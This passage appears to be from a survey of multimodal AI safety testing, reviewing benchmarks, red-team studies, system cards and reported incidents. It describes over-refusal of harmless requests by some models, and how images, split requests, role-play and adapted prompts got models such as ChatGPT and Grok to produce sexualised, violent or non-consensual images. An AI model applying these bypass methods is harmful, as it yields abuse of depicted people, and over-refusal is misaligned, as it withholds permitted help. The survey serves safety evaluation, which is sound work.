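Suppose the bakery's assistant gives away the recipe for 4% of the original requests when typed, 20% of the split requests when typed, and 22% of the split requests when the phrase is in a picture. Splitting then accounts for 16 points of the increase and the picture for two. The developer should improve how the assistant handles indirect wording, which would probably help in every channel. If the rates were instead 4%, 5% and 22%, the problem would be the picture. To keep these comparisons fair, the tester should use only the requests that the model understood in every version, and report how many were left out.

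Researchers have already used parts of this approach. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) studied commands hidden in documents that a model receives either as text or as page images. The gap between text and page images depended on what the command asked for and how the document presented it. For example, Qwen followed some kinds of command in page images far more often when they were on a separate page than within the document. Moving a command to a separate page also changed its wording, so the study then examined placement and wording separately.

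*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses both the picture and the words. It pairs a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe something and one to act. Of the four pairings, only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe, such as a request to serve the food in a photo of a spoiled dish. A rule that looks only at the picture or only at the words can rank the unsafe pairing first in at most half of the groups of four. A simple classifier that read Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state did so in 95.8%, so the model had the information needed to recognise the danger. But a classifier that received separate representations of the picture and the words reached 93.0%, which means most of this information was available before the model combined them.

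## Tests in which harmless parts combine into harm

Compositional harm arises from parts that are each harmless alone, whereas the requests in *Omni-SafetyBench* were harmful from the start and the benchmark only changed which channels carried them. In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) say they were the first to define this problem. They give a mild example in which a user sends a photo of a library and writes that they have finished all their exams and want to sing a song to share their joy. The photo and the wish are both harmless, but an assistant that replies "Great idea, sing it loud!" has encouraged the user to disturb people trying to read.

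To avoid such mistakes, the model sometimes needs specific knowledge as well as the ability to notice that the place and the plan conflict. For example, a question about the best tool for cutting a piece off a statue is much more worrying if the photo shows one of China's Terracotta Warriors, which the model would have to recognize. The model may also have to work out what the user intends and what would happen if they followed its advice.

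### Why separate checks miss it

Suppose a filter checks the photo and the message separately and blocks the input if it flags either one. To stop the request to sing in the library, it has to flag the library photo or the wish to sing. Flagging the photo would also block someone who asks when the library closes, and flagging the wish would also block someone who wants to sing at a party.

A more flexible filter could give each part a risk score and block the input if the total is above a threshold. This can catch one harmful pairing, but it fails when the same parts are harmful in some pairings and harmless in others. For example, we could add a second photo, of a karaoke bar, and a second message, from someone who wants to ask everyone for silence. Singing in the library and demanding silence in the karaoke bar are both inconsiderate, while the other two pairings are fine. The two bad pairings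 contain the same four parts as the two good ones, so their combined scores are equal. If the filter blocks both bad pairings, it must also block at least one good one.

Testing the photos and messages separately, however many times, doesn't show that they are safe together. An assistant could handle millions of library photos with neutral questions and millions of messages about singing without a single failure, and still give bad advice whenever a library photo comes with a message about singing.

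The safety filters of two commercial services rated 94.8% and 96.0% of Wang and colleagues' examples as harmless. Wang and colleagues then tested 15 models on 167 examples written by people. By their published rates, only three models responded safely more than half the time: GPT-4V (53.3%), Gemini 1.5 (52.1%) and GPT-4o (50.9%). With so few examples, the differences between these three could easily be due to chance.

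The test is small partly because good examples are hard to make. Wang and colleagues tried to automate the process, starting with 2,000 photos, for which GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions. Only 102 passed the automatic check and human review.

### Models that answer in text

A high failure rate on harmless-looking pairs means more if the same models do better when the danger is visible in one part. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *USB*, provide a comparison of this kind. Their main test set has 14,126 pairs of images and text in 61 risk categories, and it covers all four combinations of risky or harmless pictures with risky or harmless words. These are attack success rates for five of the 17 models, averaged over the benchmark's three main domains:

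| Model | Both risky | Only the words risky | Only the picture risky | Both harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 4% | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 22% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 32% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27% | 33% | 68% | 79% |
| VILA-13B | 89% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

GPT-4o failed on 73% of the pairs in which both the words and the picture were harmless, 51 points more than when only the words were risky and 13 points more than when only the picture was. Most of the increase therefore comes from harmless wording, whatever the picture shows. Switching from risky to harmless words raised GPT-4o's log-odds of failure by 1.9 when the picture was risky, and by only 0.3 more when it was harmless. VILA-13B failed on almost every pair, so hiding the danger made no difference.

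These comparisons aren't exact, because each column contains different requests. Every input also includes both a picture and text, so there is no control with only one of them. The rates are higher than they would be for a random sample of requests, because Zheng and colleagues tested the items on ten models and rewrote or dropped those that drew no harmful responses. Some of the harm is also minor or debatable. For example, the benchmark lists a picture of a sticker paired with the question "How can I reproduce this sticker?" under violations of business ethics.

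Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the lowest failure rates, but it also refused 26% of a separate set of harmless requests, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Apple, is a more detailed test that pairs 8,187 real photos with written queries. People labelled each photo, each query and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent, such as a history lesson about a war. Three labels for each of three judgments give 27 conceivable patterns, but only 17 occurred in practice, partly because some are contradictory. For example, a pair can't be safe if its text is clearly unsafe.

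The models' main task was to label the pairs rather than answer them. When the photo, the query and the pair were all unsafe, accuracy was about 90%. When a safe photo and a safe query made an unsafe pair, accuracy ranged from about 20% to 55% across the five models whose results Palaskar and colleagues plot. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, so some models did worse than chance on these pairs.

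The models also made the opposite mistake, labelling acceptable pairs as unsafe because one part looked dangerous. Instructions could shift the balance between the two errors but not remove them. When the instructions emphasised harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs but also 62% of borderline ones, which it should have answered. When they emphasised helpfulness, it refused 10% of borderline pairs but only 54% of unsafe ones.

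*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to three inputs. Each of its 1,196 scenarios has an image, a sound clip and a written remark, and the model has to decide whether the situation is safe. The scenarios come in pairs that differ in only one or two conditions. One scenario in each pair is safe and the other is unsafe, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

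The best models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did only moderately better, averaging 64.5% and 64.4%. Gemini recognised 81% of the unsafe scenarios that involved physical harm but only 44% of those that involved social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation. It correctly labelled only 33% of the safe scenarios about crime. The models often focused on one suspicious detail. In one safe scenario, a driver's phone receives a message, and the models concluded that the driver was using the phone.

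*MCBench* measures judgment, so a developer can't tell from a low score how often the model would give harmful help. It also has no versions with only one or two of the three inputs, so it can't be used to measure how much harder the task becomes with each added input.

### One harmful outcome, seven routes

Harmless inputs can also combine into a harmful output, for example when a model merges two innocent photos into a damaging fake. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniSAFE* with 6,802 items and seven pairings of input and output types. Their main idea was to keep the harmful outcome the same while changing how the user asks for it.

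Suppose the unwanted outcome is a fake photo of a mouse on the bakery's house cake, which someone could use to damage the shop's reputation. A user could describe the whole scene in words, send a real photo of the cake and ask the model to add a mouse, send separate photos of the cake and a mouse to combine, or build up the picture over several rounds of editing. The model should decline in each case, because the result would be the same fake.

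The benchmark has 781 such outcomes for pictures, each in four versions, and 1,226 for text, each in three. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the scenarios, and experts then reviewed them. Three models judged the answers, and their average ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample, with a correlation of 0.96. These are the attack success rates for two commercial models and one open model:

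| Input | Output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 44.3% |
| Image | Text | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.8% |
| Image and text | Text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Text | Image | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Image to edit, with text | Image | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Several images to combine, with text | Image | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| Several rounds of editing | Image | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% |

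Mixing inputs made GPT-5 more likely to give harmful answers. Its text answers were harmful 12.7% of the time when the request combined an image and text, about twice the 6.2% for text alone. The pictures it produced were harmful 26.4% of the time when the request was a written description and 34.8% when the request gave it several images to combine. With this many items, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

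Gemini 2.5, by contrast, produced harmful images about as often when asked to combine images (43.5%) as when asked in words (44.0%), although editing requests produced them more often. The average severity rating was still higher for combined images, at 1.62 out of 3 compared with 1.32 for requests in words. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1 and a harmful output 2 or 3, so Gemini must have refused less often, produced worse pictures, or both. Its text answers were also no more harmful with an added image than with text alone.

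The type of output affected the rate of harmful content more than the number of inputs did. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 6.2% of written requests for text but 26.4% of written requests for pictures. The rate was higher for pictures in 11 of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested on both. The exception, Nexus-GEN, had nearly equal rates.

This comparison is weaker than those within one type of output, because the harmful outcomes for pictures and text differ. A request for violent imagery may be easier to fulfil than one for dangerous instructions, or a judge may be stricter about it. The Gemini tests also used different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

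A real difference is plausible, though, because GPT-5 usually refused requests for text in its own words, while every refused request for a picture was blocked by the surrounding system. If picture requests are screened only by a filter, without the model's own refusals, more harmful ones are likely to get through. A developer who has measured the refusal rate for text therefore can't assume the same rate for pictures, even when both kinds of request are typed.

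### When failure at the task looks like safety

OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures for 55.8% of written descriptions, 26.1% of requests to combine images, and 17.4% of requests with several rounds of editing. The last two rates are probably lower because OmniGen2 couldn't carry out the harder tasks, not because complex inputs are safer. In the bakery example, it might return the cake without the mouse.

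The severity ratings support this explanation. When Show-o, another open model, answered an image with text, its attack success rate was 0.0% and its average rating was 1.00. With no harmful answers, that average is possible only if the model never refused, so it must have responded to every request but failed to produce anything harmful.

Its successor, Show-o2, is more capable and had higher rates on every task they share. The rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for written requests answered in text, and from 5.3% to 39.9% for an image with text. Greater ability may not explain the whole increase, since Show-o2 is also built on a different language model. Across four open models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between scores on a general test of understanding and the rate of harmful text answers. For pictures, the correlation with a test of generation ability was 0.53. Four models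 are too few to establish a general rule, and a correlation of 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests models that turn a starting image and a text prompt into a video. It similarly found that existing jailbreak methods sometimes made the videos less harmful, because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions.

A tester can guard against this by giving the model a harmless task of the same difficulty. If the model can't combine two photos to put a spoon next to the cake, its failure to add a mouse doesn't show whether it is safe.

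### All 11 mixed combinations

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) covers every mixed combination of text, image, audio and video. It tests generators with 11,024 requests for harmful videos with sound. Some requests are direct, while others disguise the goal, manipulate the input or spread the events over time. Only 1,450 are compositional in the strict sense, meaning that each part is harmless alone. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless parts, and in the remaining 2,350 every part is harmful.

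Jiang and colleagues first tried three AI judges, but these agreed unanimously on only 62% and sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. So an AI judge, like the model under test, can fail to recognize compositional harm. Three experts then watched all 32,592 generated videos and agreed unanimously on 96% of them.

These are the attack success rates for the four generators. A dash means that the study didn't test that combination on that generator:

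| Inputs | Requests | LTX-2 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image | 1,849 | 86.8% | 37.4% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| Text, audio | 1,700 | 89.2% | 52.6% | – | 70.1% |
| Text, video | 1,300 | 92.0% | 41.9% | 76.1% | – |
| Image, audio | 1,500 | 99.1% | 20.9% | 64.9% | 85.4% |
| Image, video | 1,200 | 92.3% | 18.0% | 75.0% | – |
| Audio, video | 1,300 | 98.5% | 15.0% | 66.8% | – |
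| Text, image, audio | 475 | 88.2% | 48.6% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Text, image, video | 325 | 84.9% | 48.3% | 79.1% | – |
| Text, audio, video | 375 | 83.7% | 65.9% | 81.3% | – |
| Image, audio, video | 325 | 92.9% | 5.5% | 69.9% | – |
| All four | 675 | 89.3% | 36.0% | 79.6% | – |

The overall risk rate rose steadily with the number of inputs only for MiniMax-H3, from 72% with two inputs to 76% with three and 80% with four. For Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, it rose from 32% to 44% and then fell to 36%. LTX-2 did slightly worse with two inputs (93%) than with three (87%) or four (89%). The mix of attack types also varies with the number of inputs, but for Seedance this would explain only about one point of the 11-point rise from two inputs to three.

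Whether the request includes text is a better guide than the number of inputs. Seedance's rate was at least 36% for every combination with text and at most 21% for every combination without it. Adding text to audio and video raised the rate from 15% to 66%. LTX-2 showed the opposite pattern, with a higher rate for every combination without text than for any combination with it.

The study can't show what causes these patterns. An attack counts as successful only if the video contains the intended harm, so a low success rate may mean that the safeguards worked or that the generator misunderstood the request. Seedance's 5.5% success rate for image, audio and video could have either cause. The benchmark also has no single-input requests, so it can't measure how much a second input adds to the success rate.

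Jiang and colleagues kept the harmful part of each request the same and added harmless parts, which made the requests harder to detect. The share caught by one model acting as a guardrail fell from 79% to 60%, and the share caught by another fell from 73% to 56%. This is the reverse of compositional harm, because the harmful part was always visible and the harmless parts acted as distractions.

### Interaction or hidden intent

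When the parts of a request are harmless alone, only the combination can fail, so these tests are almost bound to show a large interaction between channels. But that interaction may come from the meaning of the request and have little to do with the channels. An assistant might also encourage someone who typed the whole request as text, such as "I'm in the library and I've just passed my exams, so I want to sing for everyone".

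As with the split requests in *Omni-SafetyBench*, it matters whether a model does worse when the meaning is spread over several channels than when a typed message implies the same meaning.

*MCBench* comes closest to testing this. Luong and colleagues replaced the images and sounds with written descriptions and asked the models to judge the same scenarios. Accuracy rose substantially for the larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly at all for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from receiving the information as images and sounds. However, the descriptions were the ones used to create the images and sounds, so they probably pointed to the important details and left out many others that a photo would contain.

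The models tended to miss those details. Luong and colleagues checked how many of the decisive conditions appeared in the models' written reasoning, and even Gemini mentioned fewer than half in every category. A model might mention a "professional office setting", for example, but miss the decisive condition, that an interview had ended abruptly. The judge in this check agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the exact shares are uncertain.

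In another experiment, the models received the decisive conditions directly, in writing. They then recognised at least 98% of the unsafe scenarios, but they also labelled many more of the safe ones as unsafe. These overall accuracies, calculated from the published results, give equal weight to safe and unsafe scenarios:

| Model | With image, sound and text | With the decisive conditions in writing |
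|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 55% | 65% |

When all the facts were given in text, two models improved moderately and one got slightly worse. If the models had only failed to see or hear what mattered, the text should have solved most of the problem, so much of the weakness seems to be in how they judge a situation.

*VLSU* provides evidence that models can fail to combine a photo and a query. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both correctly when it saw them separately. Palaskar and colleagues interpret this as a gap in cross-modal understanding, but a correct label doesn't prove that the model understood the photo or the query. A model that overlooks the bookshelves in the library photo will still correctly label it "safe". If the model then misjudges the photo paired with the query about singing, the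 error will count as a failure to combine.

Misjudging the photo or the query on its own also seems to contribute to the errors. If mistakes on photos and queries are unrelated, the published accuracies imply that the models would have labelled both parts correctly in 39% to 58% of all pairs. Among the pairs they got wrong, the share was lower, at 34%, as one would expect if a mistake about one part often leads to a mistake about the pair.

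Palaskar and colleagues also told models to assess the photo, then the text, and then the two together. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.54 but barely changed Gemini 2.5's, which went from 0.65 to 0.64. People scored 0.91. GPT-4o may therefore have failed on some pairs because it didn't consider the parts together, but the instruction didn't bring either model close to human performance.

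*UniSAFE* holds the harmful outcome constant but words its mixed requests to make each part seem safe. GPT-5's higher rate with an image and text could therefore come from the image, the more innocent wording, or both. *USB*'s results suggest that wording accounts for a large part of such differences.

These tests show that models can fail on combinations whose parts would each pass any separate check. They give weaker evidence that combining channels causes the failures, and hidden intent probably explains much of the problem. As with *Omni-SafetyBench*, a text version of each item would help separate these two causes, provided the danger stays as implicit as in the original.

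## Evidence from released models

Most of the benchmarks so far use requests that researchers generated with software or adapted from older collections. Red teams, groups of people who try to make a model misbehave, can come up with more varied requests. Developers also publish test results for the models they release, and journalists report failures that occur in use.

### Human red teams and two generations of models

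For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 26 experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only partner with the same goal and style of persuasion. The researchers sent every prompt to four models, and 17 people rated the 2,904 responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

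They later sent the identical prompts to the successors of those four models, and 12 people rated another 2,904 responses. These attack success rates count any rating above "not at all harmful":

| Older → newer model | Older, text only | Older, with image | Newer, text only | Newer, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% | 9% | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
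| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% | 61% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| Average | 34% | 31% | 35% | 33% |

Text-only prompts worked slightly better on average in both rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points on the older models and 2 on the newer ones. But they didn't work better on every model, and the gaps changed between generations. GPT-4o's large gap disappeared in GPT-5, Qwen VL Plus's gap, which favored image prompts, nearly closed in Qwen Omni, and Pixtral's widened from two points to ten. Successful image prompts rose threefold from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and a developer who had concluded from GPT-4o that images need less attention would have missed that rise.

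GPT-4o's apparent safety advantage with images probably had more to do with refusals than with how well it understood pictures. In the fitted results, it gave a stock refusal to 83% of the prompts with an image and 40% of those without. GPT-5 did so less than 1% of the time in either case, and usually wrote a harmless answer instead. GPT-4o mini also refused more readily when Zhang and colleagues attached a blank picture.

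The table's rates also count mild and severe harm equally. GPT-5's overall rate was higher than GPT-4o's (27% compared with 19%) only because raters found more of its answers mildly harmful. If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse count, GPT-5's rate was lower (13% compared with 15%). Claude's rate rose by both measures, from 6% to 8% by the stricter one.

Some of these changes could come from the new raters. But the same 12 people judged both kinds of prompt, so stricter judging alone should have raised all of the rates. Instead, GPT's rate rose for prompts with images and fell slightly for text-only prompts, while Pixtral's fell for both.

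The paired prompts only partly isolate the effect of the image. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the picture was harmless and the harmful part stayed in the text. Only 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless words, and the other 89 had writing in the picture. Some text-only versions also had to name a person or object that the image version only showed.

The style of persuasion seems to have mattered more than how the image was used. Fitted success rates ranged from 18% to 26% across the three ways of using an image, and from 7% (telling the model to ignore its instructions) to 32% (role-play) across the main styles of persuasion.

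### Seven models in three modes of use

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, compared seven released models. Five chat models answered requests in text alone and requests that combined text with images. Two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, received written requests for pictures. These are the chat models' average shares of safe responses:

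| Model | Text | Text, under attack | Image and text | Image and text, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 54% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80% | 33% | 83% | 79% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82% | 31% | 72% | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 46% | 68% | 68% |

Ma and colleagues used stronger attacks in text than with images, which may partly explain why attacks appear to work far better in text. In text, they applied 30 methods to each of 100 harmful requests, and some of those methods adapted over a conversation. With images, they used prepared prompts from three published collections, because making new attack images for each model takes a long time and gives unstable results. They measured resistance to a persistent attacker only in text, where GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods for 6% of the requests and the other models did so for 4% or fewer.

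In the text results, the judge model classed 81% of GPT-5.2's responses to attacks as refusals but only 54% as safe, so it must have labelled at least 26% as both refusals and unsafe. Either GPT-5.2 often refuses and then helps anyway, or the judge makes many mistakes.

The design is better suited to comparing models within one column and checking whether they rank in the same order with and without images. On ordinary requests, GPT-5.2 came first and Grok 4.1 Fast last in both modes, but the three models between them changed order. Much of the change comes from a multiple-choice test of social bias, which has no counterpart among the image tests. Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on it, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used another Qwen model to filter out the easy questions, leaving those that Qwen models tend to get wrong.

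Without that test, the text averages are 90% for GPT-5.2, 89% for Qwen3-VL, 85% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao 1.8, and 66% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini is ahead of Doubao by half a point, so the models rank in the same order as they do for images with text. This is modest evidence that models that are safer with text also tend to be safer with images. It would be stronger if the reason for leaving out the test had been given before the results were known.

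The models' text and image rankings matched less closely under attack. GPT-5.2 was still first and Doubao last in both modes, but Grok was second in text and fourth with images.

Ma and colleagues also reused the 167 examples that include the library photo. Their five models responded safely to 87% to 98% of them, compared with 53% for the best model in the original study. Models have probably improved, but Ma and colleagues also used a different judge, Qwen3Guard, a moderation model that reads only text. Unless it also received a description of the photo, it would have had no basis for marking a reply that encouraged the user to sing as unsafe.

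Language sometimes made a bigger difference than modality. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Ma and colleagues picked out this extreme case, but a test in English alone would have missed it.

For the image generators, they used two attack methods on three types of forbidden picture, with 100 prompts for each. These are the results for the more effective method:

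| Type of picture | Nano Banana Pro refused | Nano Banana Pro harmful | Seedream 4.5 refused | Seedream 4.5 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 58% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 57% | 19% |
| Hate | 43% | 33% | 11% | 84% |

Ma and colleagues report average safe rates of 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 20% for Seedream, counting only harmless pictures as safe. If refusals also count as safe, as they do in their tests of chat models, the averages are 72% and 62%, which narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 10. Seedream produced fewer harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro in two of the three categories, and its higher average rate of harmful pictures comes entirely from hateful images.

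The attack used made a larger difference than the generator. With the simpler attack, an average of 3% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures and 14% of Seedream's were harmful. With the more effective attack, the averages were 28% and 38%. A tester who tried only the simpler attack would have badly underestimated the risk from both generators.

The generators also received 315 openly harmful requests without any attack. The summary lists safe rates of 60% for Nano Banana Pro and 48% for the other generator, but the detailed results list 52% and 40%. Nano Banana Pro leads by 12 points in both. These rates aren't comparable with those for chat models because the requests were different. *UniSAFE* is a better source for comparing types of output, although its requests for pictures and text differ too.

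### What developers publish

Developers can test their models before release and with more access than outsiders have, but they decide which results to publish. OpenAI released its safety report, or system card, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the computer-vision company Roboflow, both this model and GPT-6.2 Astra take text and images and produce text.

For the card's section on vision, OpenAI sent Astra disallowed requests that combined text and images and measured how often it responded safely. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The section gives no results for the same requests in text alone, so an outsider can't use it to work out how much difference the images made.

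OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests in more detail, but does not mention images. One test uses a fixed set of attacks that other models devised to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI expected. A high score on such a set is good evidence that a model resists known attacks, but real attackers can adapt to the new model.

OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. It also ran conversations in which attackers adjusted to the model's replies, and counted a defence as successful only if every attempt failed. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Running it with pictures would help show whether the improvement extends beyond text.

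OpenAI reports that the share of prompt injection attacks through outside material that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in failures. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 500 attempts would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI gives only a single overall rate, so a reader can't tell whether instructions in pictures succeed more often than instructions in text.

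The table compares what several released models accept with what OpenAI tested in its vision and jailbreak sections (for GPT-6 Astra) and what Ma and colleagues tested (for the rest):

| Model | Accepts | Produces | Tested alone | Tested together | Without results in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Text | Text | Text and images | Images alone |
| GPT-5.2 | Text, images | Text | Text | Text and images | Images alone |
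| Qwen3-VL | Text, images, video | Text | Text | Text and images | Images alone, anything with video |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Text | Text and images | Images alone, anything with audio or video |
| Nano Banana Pro | Text, images | Images | Text | None | Anything with an image as input |

Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. For example, the revised *Omni-SafetyBench* tested Gemini 3 Pro with audio and video. But it used different requests and a different judge from Ma and colleagues, so a reader can't combine the results into one comparison of all four modalities.

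Vision also has its own section in two later OpenAI publications, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), however, groups its tests for dangerous capabilities by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity. This grouping makes sense for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the model gives more help when shown a photograph of laboratory equipment than when given a written description.

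System cards are also a poor guide to everyday risk. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from difficult conversations that its existing models didn't handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. It runs these tests without the product's filters, which may catch some of the failures. It also advises against comparing most scores from different cards, because its policies, test data and judges change. The Astra card omits two older tests of prompt injection because they had become too easy for recent models.

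These choices are reasonable for tracking progress from one model to the next. But a low score on images and a high score on text might only mean that OpenAI chose harder examples for images. Testing Gemini 4 Live the way OpenAI tested Astra, with text alone and one mixed combination, would also leave most of Gemini's 45 input-output routes unmeasured.

### Failures in public use

A single confirmed incident is enough to prove that a released product can fail with all its safeguards running. Several recent incidents involved pictures.

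In June 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard showed the BBC that a written prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports this and notes that the people in the images were AI-generated adults. The researchers had alerted OpenAI in May but received only an automated reply. They believe someone then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it.

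Mindgard's prompt got past two OpenAI safeguards. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI's safety documents describe text classifiers that should block harmful requests before the model generates an image, and a reasoning model that checks the image before the user sees it.

The following month, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, from a different developer, SpaceXAI. The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, so a filter that looks for forbidden words in the request would find little to block. Stopping such images would then depend mostly on the model itself and on the check of the finished picture. The two products may share a weakness, perhaps because both models learned from similar images, but one prompt isn't enough to establish the cause.

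In an earlier case, people used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent, according to a WIRED report relayed in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025). The photo is harmless, and so is a request to change someone's outfit if it comes from a clothing shop with a willing model. The harm depends largely on consent, which neither the photo nor the words reveal. Even an AI model that combined its inputs perfectly would lack this information, so a developer has to either restrict such edits generally or find another way to establish consent.

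Blocking one method of attack may not prevent the harmful output. Mindgard found that ChatGPT could produce nude pictures of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers then showed the BBC a new picture they had made with a different method. A tester who repeated only the original attack would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often a channel fails, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people used it. Suppose the bakery hears of three customers who got the recipe by phone and three who got it by typing. If 1,000 customers called and 100,000 typed, the failure rate is 0.3% by phone and 0.003% by typing, a hundredfold difference despite the equal number of incidents.

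Publicly reported incidents are also an uneven sample. Mindgard was looking for failures in image generation, and a shocking picture makes a better news story than a harmful spoken reply. The shortage of comparable stories about sound in this section is therefore no reason to think speech is safer. Low incident counts can also reflect hard work by defenders, as OWASP argued about prompt injection.

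Developers could provide the missing totals by checking a random sample of real requests from each channel and publishing the sample size and the number of harmful responses. Outsiders could then estimate each channel's failure rate. They would still need matched requests to find out whether the channel caused any difference, because people who speak to an assistant may ask for different things from people who type.

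## What a full evaluation must contain and what it costs

Each existing test lacks a feature that another has. For example, *Omni-SafetyBench* sends the same requests through nine combinations of modalities but includes no harmless requests, while MUSE runs long conversations but only converts text into other forms. A full evaluation needs all of these features. They are fairly easy to design, but they multiply the number of responses that models have to produce and people have to check.

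### Decisions before the first test

The evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, what they want, what access they have and how long they will keep trying. For the bakery's assistant, the attacker might be a customer without technical skills who can send 20 messages of any kind and succeeds if a reply contains the full list of ingredients for the house cake. Without a threat model, testers may spend their budget testing against the wrong attacker. The sound disturbances that Hussain and colleagues made, for instance, require full access to the model, which someone phoning the bakery doesn't have.

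The purpose of a test also determines which requests to use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a service will fail. An estimate requires inputs that represent the intended use. These inputs may reveal fewer unknown faults, but they give stronger evidence about that use. The paper treats safety as separate from reliability, but the distinction is just as useful here. The bakery would want to know both how often ordinary customers get the recipe and how hard it is for a determined customer to get it.

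Next, the developer lists every supported combination of inputs and outputs in a table and marks which ones the evaluation covers. For Gemini 4 Live, this table would have 45 cells. The table stops readers from assuming that a result for typed requests also covers speech.

Guardrails need such a table too. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, on images without any conversation. The guardrail labelled every image safe, yet its average accuracy was 64% because most of the images were harmless.

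### The requests

Most of the evaluation is a parallel set, which presents the same requests in every combination of input types the model supports. This exposes a weak input type that an average over different requests could hide. The evaluation should also include an all-text version of every request that is split across input types, to separate the effect of the input types from that of indirect wording.

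Compositional items, such as the library photo with the wish to sing, catch failures that appear only when individually harmless parts are combined. Each item should have a text-only version in which the danger is equally implicit, and a harmless version that differs in one part, such as the same photo with a question about opening hours. A model that treats every library photo as dangerous would do badly on the harmless version.

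Conversations over several turns catch models that refuse a direct request but gradually comply, as those in MUSE often did. Finally, harmless requests in every combination catch unnecessary refusals. Some of these must resemble the harmful requests, because a model may answer everyday questions but refuse sensitive but harmless ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did when a blank picture was attached. The bakery's tests could include a customer asking whether the house cake contains nuts, which the assistant should answer even though the question is about an ingredient.

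### Whether the model understood the input

A comprehension check catches answers that are safe only because the model misread or misheard the request. Even the leading models of late 2026 need this check for pictures. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the mugs without rising steam in a photo. The prompts came in families of four close variants.

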